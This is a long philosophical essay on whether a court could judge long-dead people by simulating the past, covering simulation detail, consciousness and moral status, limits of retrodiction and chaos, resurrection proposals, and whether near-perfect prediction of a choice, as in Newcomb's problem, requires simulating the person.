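# Simulating the past to judge people, and whether the simulated people would be conscious

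## What it means to judge people by simulating the past

Judging people by simulating the past means computing a period of history in enough detail to see what particular people did, or what they would have done if things had gone differently, and then holding them accountable for it. Nobody can do this now, and perhaps nobody ever will. Philosophers have worked on most of the questions it raises, but usually separately and for other reasons.

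Suppose a court wants to know whether a long-dead official ordered a massacre, and the surviving evidence does not settle it. The court has a computer that can simulate the official's whole district of 1,000 people. It runs the simulation from start to end 1,000 times, each time from a different starting point that fits the evidence. The official gives the order in 630 runs, and 200 people die in each of those, but he never gives it in the other 370.

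The official either gave the order or did not, so at least 370 of the runs are wrong about him, and possibly 630, even though the result looks like a 63 percent case against him. If he was innocent, the court has simulated an innocent man committing mass murder 630 times. And if the people inside the runs can feel anything, the court has put a million of them through these events, and killed 126,000, to investigate a massacre of 200. Whether running the simulations was an atrocity or only a large calculation depends on questions about minds that a faster computer would not answer.

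### Three uses for such a machine

The court in the example is trying to find out what someone did. That question has an answer even if nobody ever learns it, and a diary found next year could show that most of the simulation runs were wrong.

A court could also use a *counterfactual run*, in which somebody changes something on purpose to see what people would have done. Suppose the official's defenders argue that he acted under threat from his superiors. The court could remove the threat from the starting point and simulate the district again. If the official still gives the order nearly every time, the defence looks weak. If his deputy, put in the same position, gives it just as often, the guilt looks less personal. Nobody can check these results against a diary, because the events never took place.

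Simulators might also test people's character in order to reward or punish them. They can invent whatever situations they like for the test, such as a bribe or a chance to hide a neighbour. But the *original*, the person who actually lived in the past, is dead, so they can reward or punish only the *simulated person*, the part of the running simulation that corresponds to him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly mentioned this use in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He observed that people who cannot be sure they live outside a simulation would have to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds, and that an afterlife would be a real possibility.

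How accurate the machine has to be depends on its use. To find out what the official did, the court needs a *faithful simulation*, in which every simulated person thinks and acts as the original did. A counterfactual run must also reproduce the people accurately, but it deliberately changes the events. Simulators who only want to test the simulated person don't need to match him to anyone, because they are judging him by what he does in the test. They run into a problem if they punish him for what the original did, or apply the verdict to the original.

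### What a simulation is, and how much detail it needs

A simulation of a massacre works out the evening's events from the morning's, while a written account or a film only describes or records them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) quotes the philosopher Stephan Hartmann's definition of simulating as imitating one process by another, where a process is something whose state changes in time. On a computer, this usually means calculating a model's state at one moment, using that to calculate the next, and so on, with results that approximate the real system.

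The court needs each step of the simulation to follow from the one before. If programmers instead force a run to match a record of what happened, they have made a *replay*, and the court learns only what was already in the record. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) drew a closely related distinction between active simulations, whose subjects act from their own psychology, and passive ones, in which the program fixes every decision beforehand while the subject has the impression of choosing freely. A court would learn nothing about an official's guilt from a passive simulation of him.

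Simulations vary enormously in detail. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation with squares of two colours on a chessboard, each with a rule about how many neighbours of its own colour it preferred, and found that even mild preferences led to a fully divided board. Someone could model the district in the same way, with 1,000 squares and some rules about obeying and fleeing. The model might show how massacres spread, but it wouldn't help establish whether this man gave this order, and nobody would worry that the squares had feelings.

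At the other extreme, Bostrom considers copying the brain's computations down to individual synapses. The surroundings need much less detail. Simulators can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when someone looks through it. They might also simulate only a few people fully and make the rest "shadow-people", with just enough detail that the fully simulated people notice nothing strange. A court might hope to simulate the official fully and the villagers as shadow-people. Bostrom doubts that this would reduce the computation much, or that anything could behave exactly like a human being without having experience.

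His estimates also suggest how much computation this would take. He puts a human brain at somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a computer with the mass of a large planet at about 10⁴². If each of the court's runs covers one year, its million simulated person-years take between 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10³⁰ operations, not counting those needed to simulate the surroundings. The planetary computer would finish in about three trillionths of a second at most. A sufficiently advanced court could therefore do the computation easily, but would still have the harder problem of knowing what starting conditions to use.

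*Retrodiction* is the reverse of prediction: working out an earlier state of the world from a later one. The court does this even though each of its simulations runs forwards. It tries possible starting points, keeps those that fit the evidence, and looks at what happens in between. A historian may be satisfied with a tendency, such as that districts governed like this one often turned violent, or with a range for the number of dead. The court needs to know what one man did on one day, which is the backward version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a point prediction.

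### Consciousness, functionalism and moral status

A creature is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is "something it is like" to be that creature, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bat, which experiences the world through echolocation, and a table, which experiences nothing. The court needs to know whether a simulated villager experiences anything.

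*Functionalism* is the best-known argument for the first answer. It holds that having a mind depends on what a thing's states do, whatever the thing is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain: the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of nerve activity may play that role. If a silicon state plays it in a Martian, the Martian is in pain too. If a computer simulates a wounded villager synapse by synapse, some state in the computer has the same relations to the simulated wound, belief and cry. A functionalist therefore has every reason to think that the villager is in pain, but not that Schelling's squares are, since they have no such states.

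A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake. A judge who objects to the simulated massacre for the villagers' sake is crediting them with moral status. A judge could also object only because watching it would coarsen the court's staff, much as Kant objected to cruelty to animals because it could lead people to mistreat other people, and that objection doesn't credit the villagers with moral status. Many philosophers recognise a highest degree, full moral status, which people today almost universally grant to ordinary adult humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, full moral status brings a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for the sake of other values. The entry lists justice, the court's only excuse for the simulation, among those values.

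### The argument in steps

With these terms the worry about the court becomes an argument, and each step can fail in its own way.

1. *A reliable verdict needs a faithful simulation.* False if a court can settle what one person did from documents, or from patterns among many people, without modelling that person's thinking.
2. *A faithful simulation must run the people in it.* False if some shortcut yields the same choices without computing the thoughts that led to them.
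3. *People run in this way are conscious.* False if experience depends on living tissue, or on some physical process that a computer only represents.
4. *Conscious beings have moral status.* False if mattering for one's own sake takes something more than having experiences.
5. *Simulated people cannot tell that they are simulated.* False if the simulation leaves some sign that a person inside could find and recognise.
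6. *So we cannot rule out that we are simulated ourselves.* False if we have evidence about our own situation that simulated people would lack.

The first premise is plausible only where the available evidence can't settle the case, as with the official. Courts convict people every day without simulating anyone, and often do so reliably.

The study of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, supports premises 2, 3 and 5 together. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that near-perfect prediction of a choice is possible only by simulating the chooser's thoughts. If functionalism is right, the simulated chooser is then conscious and cannot know whether they are the real one. Neal also argues that merely good predictions need no simulated thinker, because statistical patterns are enough. A court that accepted a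 fair amount of error might therefore never have to simulate anyone. But near-certainty is roughly what we expect of a court before it convicts someone of murder, and on Neal's argument that would require simulating people.

Premise 3 matters most, because both what the simulators owe and what we can conclude about ourselves depend on it. If it is false, the court has killed no one, and anyone who is conscious can infer that they are not a piece of running software. They could not also infer that they live in the ordinary world, because, as Dainton points out, a future technology might feed a whole false life into a biological brain without involving any conscious computers. On whether the premise is true, the philosopher David Chalmers favours functionalism, but in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024) he regards both that view and the view that consciousness is specifically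 biological as serious possibilities.

The steps also require different amounts of accuracy. Chalmers argues that for the hypothesis that we are simulated, a simulation only has to be humanlike. It must capture a way some human being might have been, which does not take infinite precision because real brains are noisy and cannot rely on exact timing. The court needs much more accuracy, because it must simulate the particular official it is judging rather than a plausible stranger with the same job and temper. So someone could decide that faithful simulation of the dead is hopeless and give up on verdicts, but they would still have to address premises 3 and 5.

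The conclusion is modest, because being unable to rule something out is much weaker than having reason to think it likely. Bostrom tried to supply such a reason with a separate argument about how many simulated people there might be.

### Where the idea comes from

People hoped that no deed was lost for good long before computers existed. Christianity and Islam both teach that God will one day judge the dead by what they did in life, from a complete record. The idea of calculating this record came later, from physics. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyse it all. "Nothing would be uncertain" to this intelligence, which would know the past as well as the future.

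Laplace applied his determinism to people too. He held that even the freest will needs a motive to act, and that if the same will acted in one situation but not in another exactly like it, its choice would be an effect without a cause. On that view, a massacre can be calculated just as an eclipse can. He thought probability comes from our partial ignorance, and he measured it by dividing the number of favourable cases by the number of all equally possible cases. The court gets its 63 percent the same way, by dividing 630 runs by 1,000. If the 1,000 starting points are not equally possible given the evidence, that figure is only the share of runs with that result, not a probability in Laplace's sense.

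Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating engines, connected physics with the last judgement. In *On the permanent Impression of our Words and Actions on the Globe*, a chapter from a book whose second edition appeared in 1838, he cites Laplace and argues that no motion ever dies out completely, so that the air is "one vast library" of everything anyone has said. In one of his cases, which is close to the court's, a slave trader has a chained man thrown into the sea to lighten the ship and escape the law. Babbage writes that on the day of judgement the victim will need no living witness, because the traces remain. Reading those traces is very different from simulating the past, because it doesn't require anyone to drown again.

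As Dainton reports it, the physicist Frank Tipler proposed that our descendants could resurrect the dead by simulating every possible human stream of consciousness. This would be feasible, on his account, because the number of possible streams is finite and our descendants will eventually have effectively unlimited processing power. They would not need to know what our lives were like. The proposal may be appealing as resurrection, but a court could not use it to judge anyone. The simulations would include an official who gave the order and another who refused, and nothing in the computer would show which of them was real.

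Bostrom's 2003 article in *The Philosophical Quarterly* made simulated forebears a subject for academic philosophy. His *ancestor simulations* are simulations by a later civilisation of people like its forebears, detailed enough for those people to be conscious. He wanted to know whether we might be living in one. His reasoning works equally well if descendants simulate their forebears "or … people like their forebears", so the simulators don't have to get their history right. However, if the court simulates a man like the official in charge of a district of people like the villagers, it can't judge the official by what that man does until it can show that the simulated past is the one that happened.

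## Whether the past can be reconstructed well enough to run

To simulate the district, the court needs a starting state, laws for calculating each moment from the one before, and enough computing power to apply them. The starting state is the hardest to get, because the court has to reconstruct it from whatever evidence has survived.

The laws used to run the simulation are another source of error. Physicists understand ordinary matter very well, but simulating a village particle by particle would take far too much computation, so the court would have to use coarser models of neurons, weather and crops. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that nobody yet had a model of even a flatworm or a single cell that captured all the important components and their interactions. A flaw in a coarser model has the same kind of effect as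 an error in the starting state, but it introduces new error at every step.

### Lost records and candidate pasts

Suppose someone finds a marble resting at the bottom of a bowl. The marble obeys deterministic laws, but knowing them doesn't reveal which side of the bowl it rolled down, because a marble from any side ends up in the same place. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel point out in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013) that Laplace's imagined intelligence, which knows the laws and the complete present state of the world, could work out the past only if the laws were deterministic and also one-to-one, so that no two pasts led to the same present.

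Physics may well be one-to-one at the level of every particle, meaning that different pasts always lead to different presents. The marble's route slightly changed the warmth and vibration of the bowl and the air. But the court has only the traces it can find and read, and many different pasts would have left those same traces.

*Possible and Impossible Inferences From Reconstructed Evolutionary Processes* (2024), a paper about inferring how species evolved, contains a definition that fits the court's position. Let E be a complete history, and let Ω(E) be the reconstruction that the surviving data on E allow. The candidate pasts are all the histories that Ω maps to the same reconstruction as E. The court can be certain of a fact if it holds in every candidate. For example, every candidate might include a massacre in the spring, while the candidates differ on who ordered it. The court's 1,000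 starting points are a sample from a set like this.

Most traces only make some candidate pasts more likely than others. Sober and Steel imagine a system with two states, 0 and 1. If it was in state 0 in the past, it is in state 0 now with probability 0.96, and if it was in state 1, it is in state 0 now with probability 0.02. Finding it in state 0 is therefore 48 times more likely if it started in state 0 than if it started in state 1. This is strong evidence by a convention they cite, which sets the threshold at 8. Even so, the system may be more likely to have started in state 1. If the odds that it started in state 0 were 1 to 99 before anyone looked, they are now 48 to 99, a probability of about 33 percent.

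Evidence also gets weaker as it passes through more hands. Information theorists measure this with mutual information, which is how much, on average, observing one thing teaches you about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The mutual information between X and Y is zero when they are independent. If a copy of a letter depends on the events only through the original letter, the copy can't carry more information about them than the original did. Sober and Steel note that the mutual information between a process's past and its present shrinks exponentially towards zero if the process keeps the same probabilities at every step, can eventually get from any state to any other, and doesn't move in fixed cycles.

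Suppose the villagers pass down a single fact, whether the official gave the order, and each retelling has a 10 percent chance of reversing it. After n retellings the story is right with probability ½(1 + 0.8ⁿ), which is 90 percent after one retelling, 66 percent after five and 55 percent after ten. A cleverer court can't do better with the same story. *Predicting the ancestral character changes in a tree* (2013) proves that no method can beat the accuracy of the best blind guess by more than √(I/2). If the court starts out undecided, this limit is also about 55 percent after ten retellings.

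More witnesses help. If 101 families each passed the story down independently, the majority version would be right about 86 percent of the time after the same ten retellings. Sober and Steel similarly argue that an ancient ancestral species with a hundred living descendants can be easier to know about than a more recent one with two. But public events leave more independent evidence than private ones. A massacre of 200 people leaves graves, orphans and many separate memories, while the event the court wants to know about, a nod to a deputy with no one else in the room, leaves almost nothing.

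### How small errors grow

Now suppose the court somehow gets a starting state that is almost exactly right. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(kt)

Here k is the rate of growth. If, for illustration, errors in the simulated district double every two days, k is about 0.35 per day. If the court then makes its data a thousand times more precise, the error still takes only about twenty days to reach the size it would have had at the start with the old data, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. With data a million times more precise, it would take about forty days.

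A year contains about 183 doublings, which multiply an error by roughly 10⁵⁵. To place everything to within a metre at the end of the year, the court would need to know the starting positions to within 10⁻⁵⁵ metres. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would grow to a metre in about 66 days.

This doesn't make every human choice unpredictable. The formula applies only while errors are small, and an official who has already ordered three massacres may order a fourth whatever the weather. Chaos matters most when someone could easily have chosen differently, and those may be the cases in which a court would want a simulation.

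The court can also use evidence from partway through the year. If a letter shows that the official was in the capital on 3 March, the court can throw out every run in which he was at home. Weather forecasters do something similar when they correct their models with new observations. But throwing out runs only helps with matters that the records bear on, and errors about everything else keep growing. If the court instead moves the official to the capital on 3 March, that part of the run becomes a replay.

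Computing backwards from today wouldn't avoid the problem, because small errors in a chaotic system with reversible laws grow in that direction too.

### What quantum mechanics adds

Quantum mechanics prevents the court from measuring a system as precisely as it likes without disturbing it. Classical physics sets no such limit, so in a classical world the court could at least hope for better instruments. According to the *no-cloning theorem*, no physical procedure can turn one system in an unknown quantum state into two systems in that state.

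The proof uses a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, that can also be in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine copies the basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, so the machine must turn the combination into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Two copies of the combination would be α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩, which is a different state unless α or β is zero. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information about α and β.

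This matters for simulating people only if their choices sometimes depend on such fine detail. Aaronson considers that an open scientific question, and he has worked out what the world might be like if they do. He imagines that some qubits, which he calls *freebits*, have survived from the beginning of the universe without their states ever depending on anything large enough for someone to measure without disturbing it. Nobody could predict how a freebit will affect events, or even assign reliable probabilities to its effects. He suggests that one might change a decision through a chain of small effects: a photon disturbs an electron, which shifts a few molecules near a sodium channel in a neuron, and the neuron fires when it otherwise wouldn't have.

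The weather is also chaotic, and nobody thinks it has any special freedom, but Aaronson thinks brains may be different. He argues that adding one butterfly to the atmosphere could change whether it storms in Shanghai on a given day next year, but would hardly change the *probability* of a storm, because the forecast already averages over millions of other butterflies. A neuron close to its threshold, however, might change the probabilities for the rest of someone's life by firing or not firing.

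If he is right, there may be no correct probability for the court's 63 percent to approximate. But freebits would not hide what the official actually did, because an order, once given, is an ordinary large-scale fact that a deputy can hear and a clerk can write down. They would be a bigger problem for counterfactual runs, where the court has no testimony or record to check the result against.

There is little evidence for freebits, and Aaronson says he is sceptical himself. The best carriers he can suggest are photons left over from the early universe, but the universe was already 380,000 years old when it released them, and someone down a deep mine would be shielded from them. He also reports that the neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky doubts that microscopic fluctuations play a role in thinking, but still concluded that current knowledge can't rule out a brain whose choices are partly undetermined.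 So the court can't assume either that freebits exist or that they don't.

Neal argues that perfect simulation of a person is impossible under current physics, but that a good simulation might need only the coarser features of a brain, and that nobody knows whether those are enough. He thinks one could probably create a conscious being quite similar to the person, an opinion he calls "somewhat, but not highly, informed". For some people, though, this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently, because a decision might depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface or on the exact timing of a reaction.

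Neal considers a living person whom someone scans in detail and then simulates in a sealed room while they make one decision. The court must simulate a dead man in an open district over a whole year. If a similar person might choose differently even under Neal's conditions, the court should expect different choices much more often.

### How much computing power it would take

Bostrom's estimates, which suggested earlier that the court could run its district in a tiny fraction of a second, use two methods to work out how much computation a brain does. The low figure, 10¹⁴ operations per second, takes the computation engineers needed to reproduce one function of the retina, contrast enhancement, and scales it up to the whole brain. The high figure, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire.

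Nick Bostrom also estimates how much computation it would take to simulate the mental life of everyone who has ever lived. In the version of his 2003 article on his website, *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, he multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He gives the product as roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but it is 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, about fifteen times as much. His planetary computer, at 10⁴² operations per second, would therefore need up to 15 millionths of a second to simulate all of human history, instead of the one millionth his total implies. The error doesn't affect his argument, which he says would hold even if the estimate were off by several orders of magnitude.

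More importantly, the estimates leave out people's surroundings and the detailed inner workings of synapses. Bostrom concedes that including the synaptic detail might take more computation, but he expects the brain's redundancy to reduce the computation needed elsewhere. For the surroundings, he would save work by filling in fine detail only when people look. The simulators could tell when it was needed by monitoring what everyone believes. If someone noticed a mistake anyway, the simulators could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and try again.

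Filling in details only when someone looks suits Bostrom's purpose, but a court can't save computation this way. If a villager looks down a well, the program can fill in dark water, and the villager will suspect nothing. But on the real morning there may have been a body in the well, and the villager may have run to tell the official. The court has to know what was there. It also can't edit a brain to remove a suspicion, because that brain would no longer think as the original did.

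The estimates also cover only a single run of a history that somebody has already chosen. If the court doesn't know the starting state, it might try every possibility and keep those that fit the evidence. At Bostrom's higher figure for the brain, one run of the district takes about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, again without the surroundings, so the planetary computer could do about 3 × 10¹⁴ runs per second. But each unknown yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possibilities, so the computer could try every combination of only 48 such facts in a second, and of about 103 in a billion years.

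A single mind may contain far more than that. In *You Only Live Twice*, the transhumanist writer Alexey Turchin uses 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ yes-or-no facts, as a typical size for a simulated mind. The court could search more cleverly, for instance by abandoning a run as soon as it contradicts a record, or by settling independent questions separately. That would help a great deal wherever evidence exists, but without evidence the computer could only list the possibilities faster.

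### Proposals to bring back the dead

Most of the people who have thought hardest about recovering past minds want to resurrect them. Turchin traces the idea of technological resurrection to the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined archaeologists of the far future reconstructing long-dead people using atomic-scale measurements and an immense simulator that could simulate the Earth's surface forwards and backwards in time. Tipler's plan to simulate every possible person needed energy from a collapsing universe, but current observations suggest that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

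Physics supports the optimists in one respect. As far as anyone knows, an isolated quantum system evolves reversibly, so burning a letter doesn't destroy the information in it. The information goes into the smoke, the ash and the light of the fire, and somebody who had all of these could in principle work backwards to the letter. Some advocates of resurrection hope to do this for the whole Earth. They would take the planet apart, measure it, and use a quantum algorithm that runs a system back to an earlier state.

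Lebedev and Vinokur (2019), in *Time-reversal of an unknown quantum state*, describe an algorithm that can reverse a quantum system's evolution without anyone knowing the system's state. It needs either a complete description of the forces governing the system or a second system that obeys exactly the same ones. The number of steps grows with the square of the system's dimension, which is how many independent states it can be in. Each extra two-state particle doubles the dimension and so quadruples the number of steps. At 10⁴² steps per second, reversing a system of 100 such particles would take about 50 billion years, and the Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Higher accuracy or longer stretches of time would require more steps.

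Experimenters have done better on a small scale. *Demonstration of universal time-reversal for quantum processes* (2022) reports a method that returned the polarisation of light, a two-state system, to its earlier state with an average fidelity of over 95 percent. The method did not require any knowledge of the process being reversed. The result is impressive, but a village is far more complex than a two-state system.

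The main obstacle may be getting the starting data rather than the number of steps. Lebedev and Vinokur note that if you know a system's forces completely and can break its evolution into elementary operations, you can undo those operations in reverse order, which is much more efficient than their general method. Aaronson was unimpressed by the publicity for an earlier experiment that supposedly reversed time on an IBM quantum computer. In *Can we reverse time to before this hypefest started?*, he remarked that anyone simulating a reversible process can reverse it by running the simulation backwards. But the court has no simulation of the official's century to run backwards. It would first have to load the present state of the world into a machine, and measuring the Earth particle by particle would destroy much of the information it needed.

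Much of that information is no longer on Earth either, because the planet constantly radiates heat and light into space. If the massacre happened 200 years ago, the light that left the district that day and escaped the atmosphere is now 200 light years away, and nothing the court sends after it can catch up. Aaronson uses the example of a Stegosaurus that may have kicked a particular rock 150 million years ago. It either did or didn't, even if nobody could now recover the answer from the complete quantum state of the solar system.

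Turchin proposes that a future AI gather all the surviving evidence, including texts, photographs and DNA from graves and old furniture, and simulate a human history consistent with what we know, without rewinding anything. In the simulation, Homer must write the *Iliad*. Simulating everyone together has an advantage over reconstructing people one at a time, because one piece of evidence can help reconstruct many minds. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it, and somebody built it.

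Turchin says that uncertainty about the past grows exponentially for more remote times, and that "our reality could have alternative pasts". For example, he says we will never know whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father. Mike Perry, in *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead*, also finds it implausible that anyone could work out where every atom used to be. He would settle for "informed guesswork" that fits the surviving records. He thinks the people this produces would be authentic versions of those who once lived, because an infinite multiverse contains identical copies of all of them.

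A court would be no better off than with Tipler's plan, because a guilty official and an innocent one could both fit the records and so both count as authentic.

So a simulation that someone could actually build would give the court many possible pasts and no way to pick out the real one. These pasts would also contain different people. Suppose the surviving registers name 400 of the district's 1,000 inhabitants. To simulate the official governing the district, the court would have to invent the other 600. Turchin accepts that people who left almost no traces would have to be background characters or the products of chance. Over 1,000 runs, the court could create as many as 600,000 people who never lived. The simulated official would resemble the real one but might not do what he did.

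## Whether accurate prediction requires running the people

The simulated official might act differently from the real one because the court started him off wrongly. But suppose the court has a complete and correct description of the official and his surroundings on the morning of the massacre. It still has to work out what he will choose. One way is to compute his thoughts through the day. But people constantly predict each other without doing that. A woman can know that her husband will order the fish without simulating his brain. If the court could predict the official like that, and do so accurately enough, it would never have to run him or anyone else.

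### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have examined such predictions most closely through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A Predictor examines you, and then you enter another room with two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both. Before you came in, the Predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both.

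Some people take one box because those who do nearly always get the million. Others take both because the million is already either there or not, and taking both adds $1,000 in either case. The interesting question for the court is how the Predictor could know what someone will choose.

Whether the Predictor has to simulate people depends on how often it is right. Suppose it is right with probability R, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. One-boxers then receive R × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxers receive $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxers do better whenever R is above 0.5005. As Neal points out, the arguments for taking one box and for taking two therefore conflict even if the Predictor is only slightly better than chance. Nozick, however, thought it crucial that the Predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take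 both boxes if it was right only 60 percent of the time. A Predictor that does slightly better than chance and one that is almost always right may have to work in completely different ways.

### When a model of a person is a person

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". He suggested that somebody could find out whether he would take the thousand by making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament, and watching what it did. A flesh-and-blood copy, made atom by atom, would be one good sort of replica. Neal, who quotes the passage, finds it strange that writers could describe this method without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

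Neal had noticed this by the mid-1980s, but the journal *Mind* rejected his paper about it. He returned to the idea in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006). He accepts that some of our actions are easy to predict, but argues that any part of a person's memory could affect what they do, so predicting the harder choices accurately would require knowing almost every detail of their memories and inclinations and using it to simulate how they will act. He concedes that there might be another way, but says that anyone who believes in one should at least hint at how it works. This challenge is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no other way exists.

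Aaronson (2005) reached the same idea independently in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and later named it. In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson calls predicting your choice of boxes "you-complete". You could decide by counting the letters in your first-grade teacher's name, or by anything else you remember, and nobody can tell beforehand which memories will matter, so the Predictor has to know everything about you. Aaronson concludes that it needs a simulation so accurate that it essentially brings another copy of you into existence. If the simulation also brought other things into existence, he would call the problem "you-hard" instead. In his 2013 essay, he adds that there seems to be no operational difference between a perfect predictor of your actions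 and a second copy of you, since both respond to every situation exactly as you would.

The example of the teacher's name shows less than it seems to. If the Predictor knew that you were going to count the letters in the name, it would need only the name, which it could get from a school register. It is harder to predict that you will think of your teacher, instead of your phone number or an argument you once read, because that depends on how your thoughts run on the day. The court also needs a model that matches the official only in the situations he actually met, or in the few it wants to put to him, and such a model might fall well short of a second copy of him.

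In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, worries that somebody might create people in this way by accident. He imagines an AI looking for the most accurate model of the humans around it, and compares this to the history of astronomy. Early astronomers fitted the movements of the planets with cycles and epicycles. Later ones modelled the planets themselves, moment by moment, accurately enough to deduce Neptune from unexplained disturbances in the path of Uranus. Yudkowsky argues that the model that best predicts what people do, including what they say about their own experience, may well be detailed enough to be a person. If someone asked such a model of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would answer yes for much the same reason that he does.

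He adds that the model might be a different person from the one it predicts. So the court could run a person and still be wrong about the official.

The comparison with astronomy also works against him. The model that led to Neptune could leave out almost everything about Uranus, including its weather and interior, because a planet's orbit hardly depends on them. Plenty of human behaviour is just as easy to predict from outside. Someone who knows none of the official's memories can predict that he will eat something today, and will almost certainly be right. So accurate prediction doesn't always require running the person. The premise is plausible only for choices that could go either way and that depend on what happens in the person's head. Newcomb's problem gives many people a choice like that, and the official may have faced one too.

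### How far statistics can go

Neal's 2026 paper describes a Predictor that someone could build today. It sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts give 16 categories. The Predictor measures how common each category is and how often the people in it take one box, then uses those figures to predict the next person's choice. This is *statistical prediction*, which relies on patterns among many people and contains no step-by-step model of anyone's thinking. The facts don't have to cause the choice. If women and men tend to choose differently, height might be useful only because shorter people are more often women.

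The Predictor would have to be somewhat dishonest to get the data. People may choose differently with real money than they say they would, so before it can predict well, the Predictor has to convince a sample of people that the game is real and that its predictions are already good.

In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a category in which 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a category in which 55 percent do. If the Predictor always predicts the majority choice in a person's category, it correctly predicts 73 percent of the one-boxers, 89 percent of the two-boxers, and 87 percent of people overall. But it could have reached 85 percent overall by guessing "two boxes" every time, so the overall figure makes it look more skilful than it is. Neal therefore requires the Predictor to be equally accurate about both kinds of people. If it predicts one box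 for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 percent of people in the larger one, it correctly predicts 77 percent of each kind.

Nothing in this calculation could be a simulated person. Apart from the random draw, the Predictor treats everyone in a category alike.

Neal also imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where the Predictor might use library loans, church membership lists or bowling scores, and is right 80 percent of the time. He assumes that figure, but experiments suggest it isn't far-fetched. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem after several dozen questions about other games. They told the participants that a program had already predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed, but the psychologists later found a simple rule, based on those answers, that would have correctly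 predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the psychologists chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

Aaronson wrote a small program that predicted whether a person would next type "f" or "d". It was usually right 70 to 80 percent of the time, because people who try to type at random alternate too often and fall into other patterns. Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, even though he knew exactly how it worked. But it was right only half the time for one student, who said he "just used his free will". A program that is right 75 percent of the time on average can therefore do no better than guessing for some people, and a court has no way of knowing whether the official was one of them.

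Language models can use far more information about an individual. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", language models given a real person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The twins were only modestly more accurate than a language model without the personal information. The researchers identified five distortions: stereotyping, too little difference between individuals, better representation of some groups than others, ideological bias, and answers that were more rational than people's own.

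Newer language models may do better, but a court couldn't convict anyone on predictions like these. The predictions are also weak evidence about the premise, because we can't learn from a twin that predicts its person badly whether a nearly perfect predictor would have to reproduce that person's thinking.

Adding more facts to a statistical model helps up to a point. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce over a million categories, and Neal estimates that counting the choices in each would require hundreds of millions of participants. If the Predictor can assume that the facts affect one another and the choice only in pairs, it needs to estimate 231 numbers instead of about two million. But this works only if people who share those facts are alike in whatever decides their choice.

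### What near-certainty requires

Neal uses an accuracy of 0.9999, or one mistake in 10,000, as his example of near-perfect prediction. At that level the Predictor can't ignore difficult cases. If one participant in a hundred is so changeable that the Predictor can only guess, it will get about half of those wrong, and its accuracy can't exceed 99.5 percent. To reach 99.99 percent, it can guess for at most one participant in 5,000.

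Such people are hard to predict because a stray memory, or even a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation, can change their choice. The Predictor could try to measure the details that lead to such events, down to the strength of individual synapses. But nobody else has ever had the same combination of synapses, so it has no earlier cases to learn from. Neal argues that the only remaining option is to use knowledge of how brains work to calculate what these details will lead to. That means computing the person's thoughts, which he calls *thought simulation*. Because a broken pencil can change the thoughts, the Predictor has to compute the room too.

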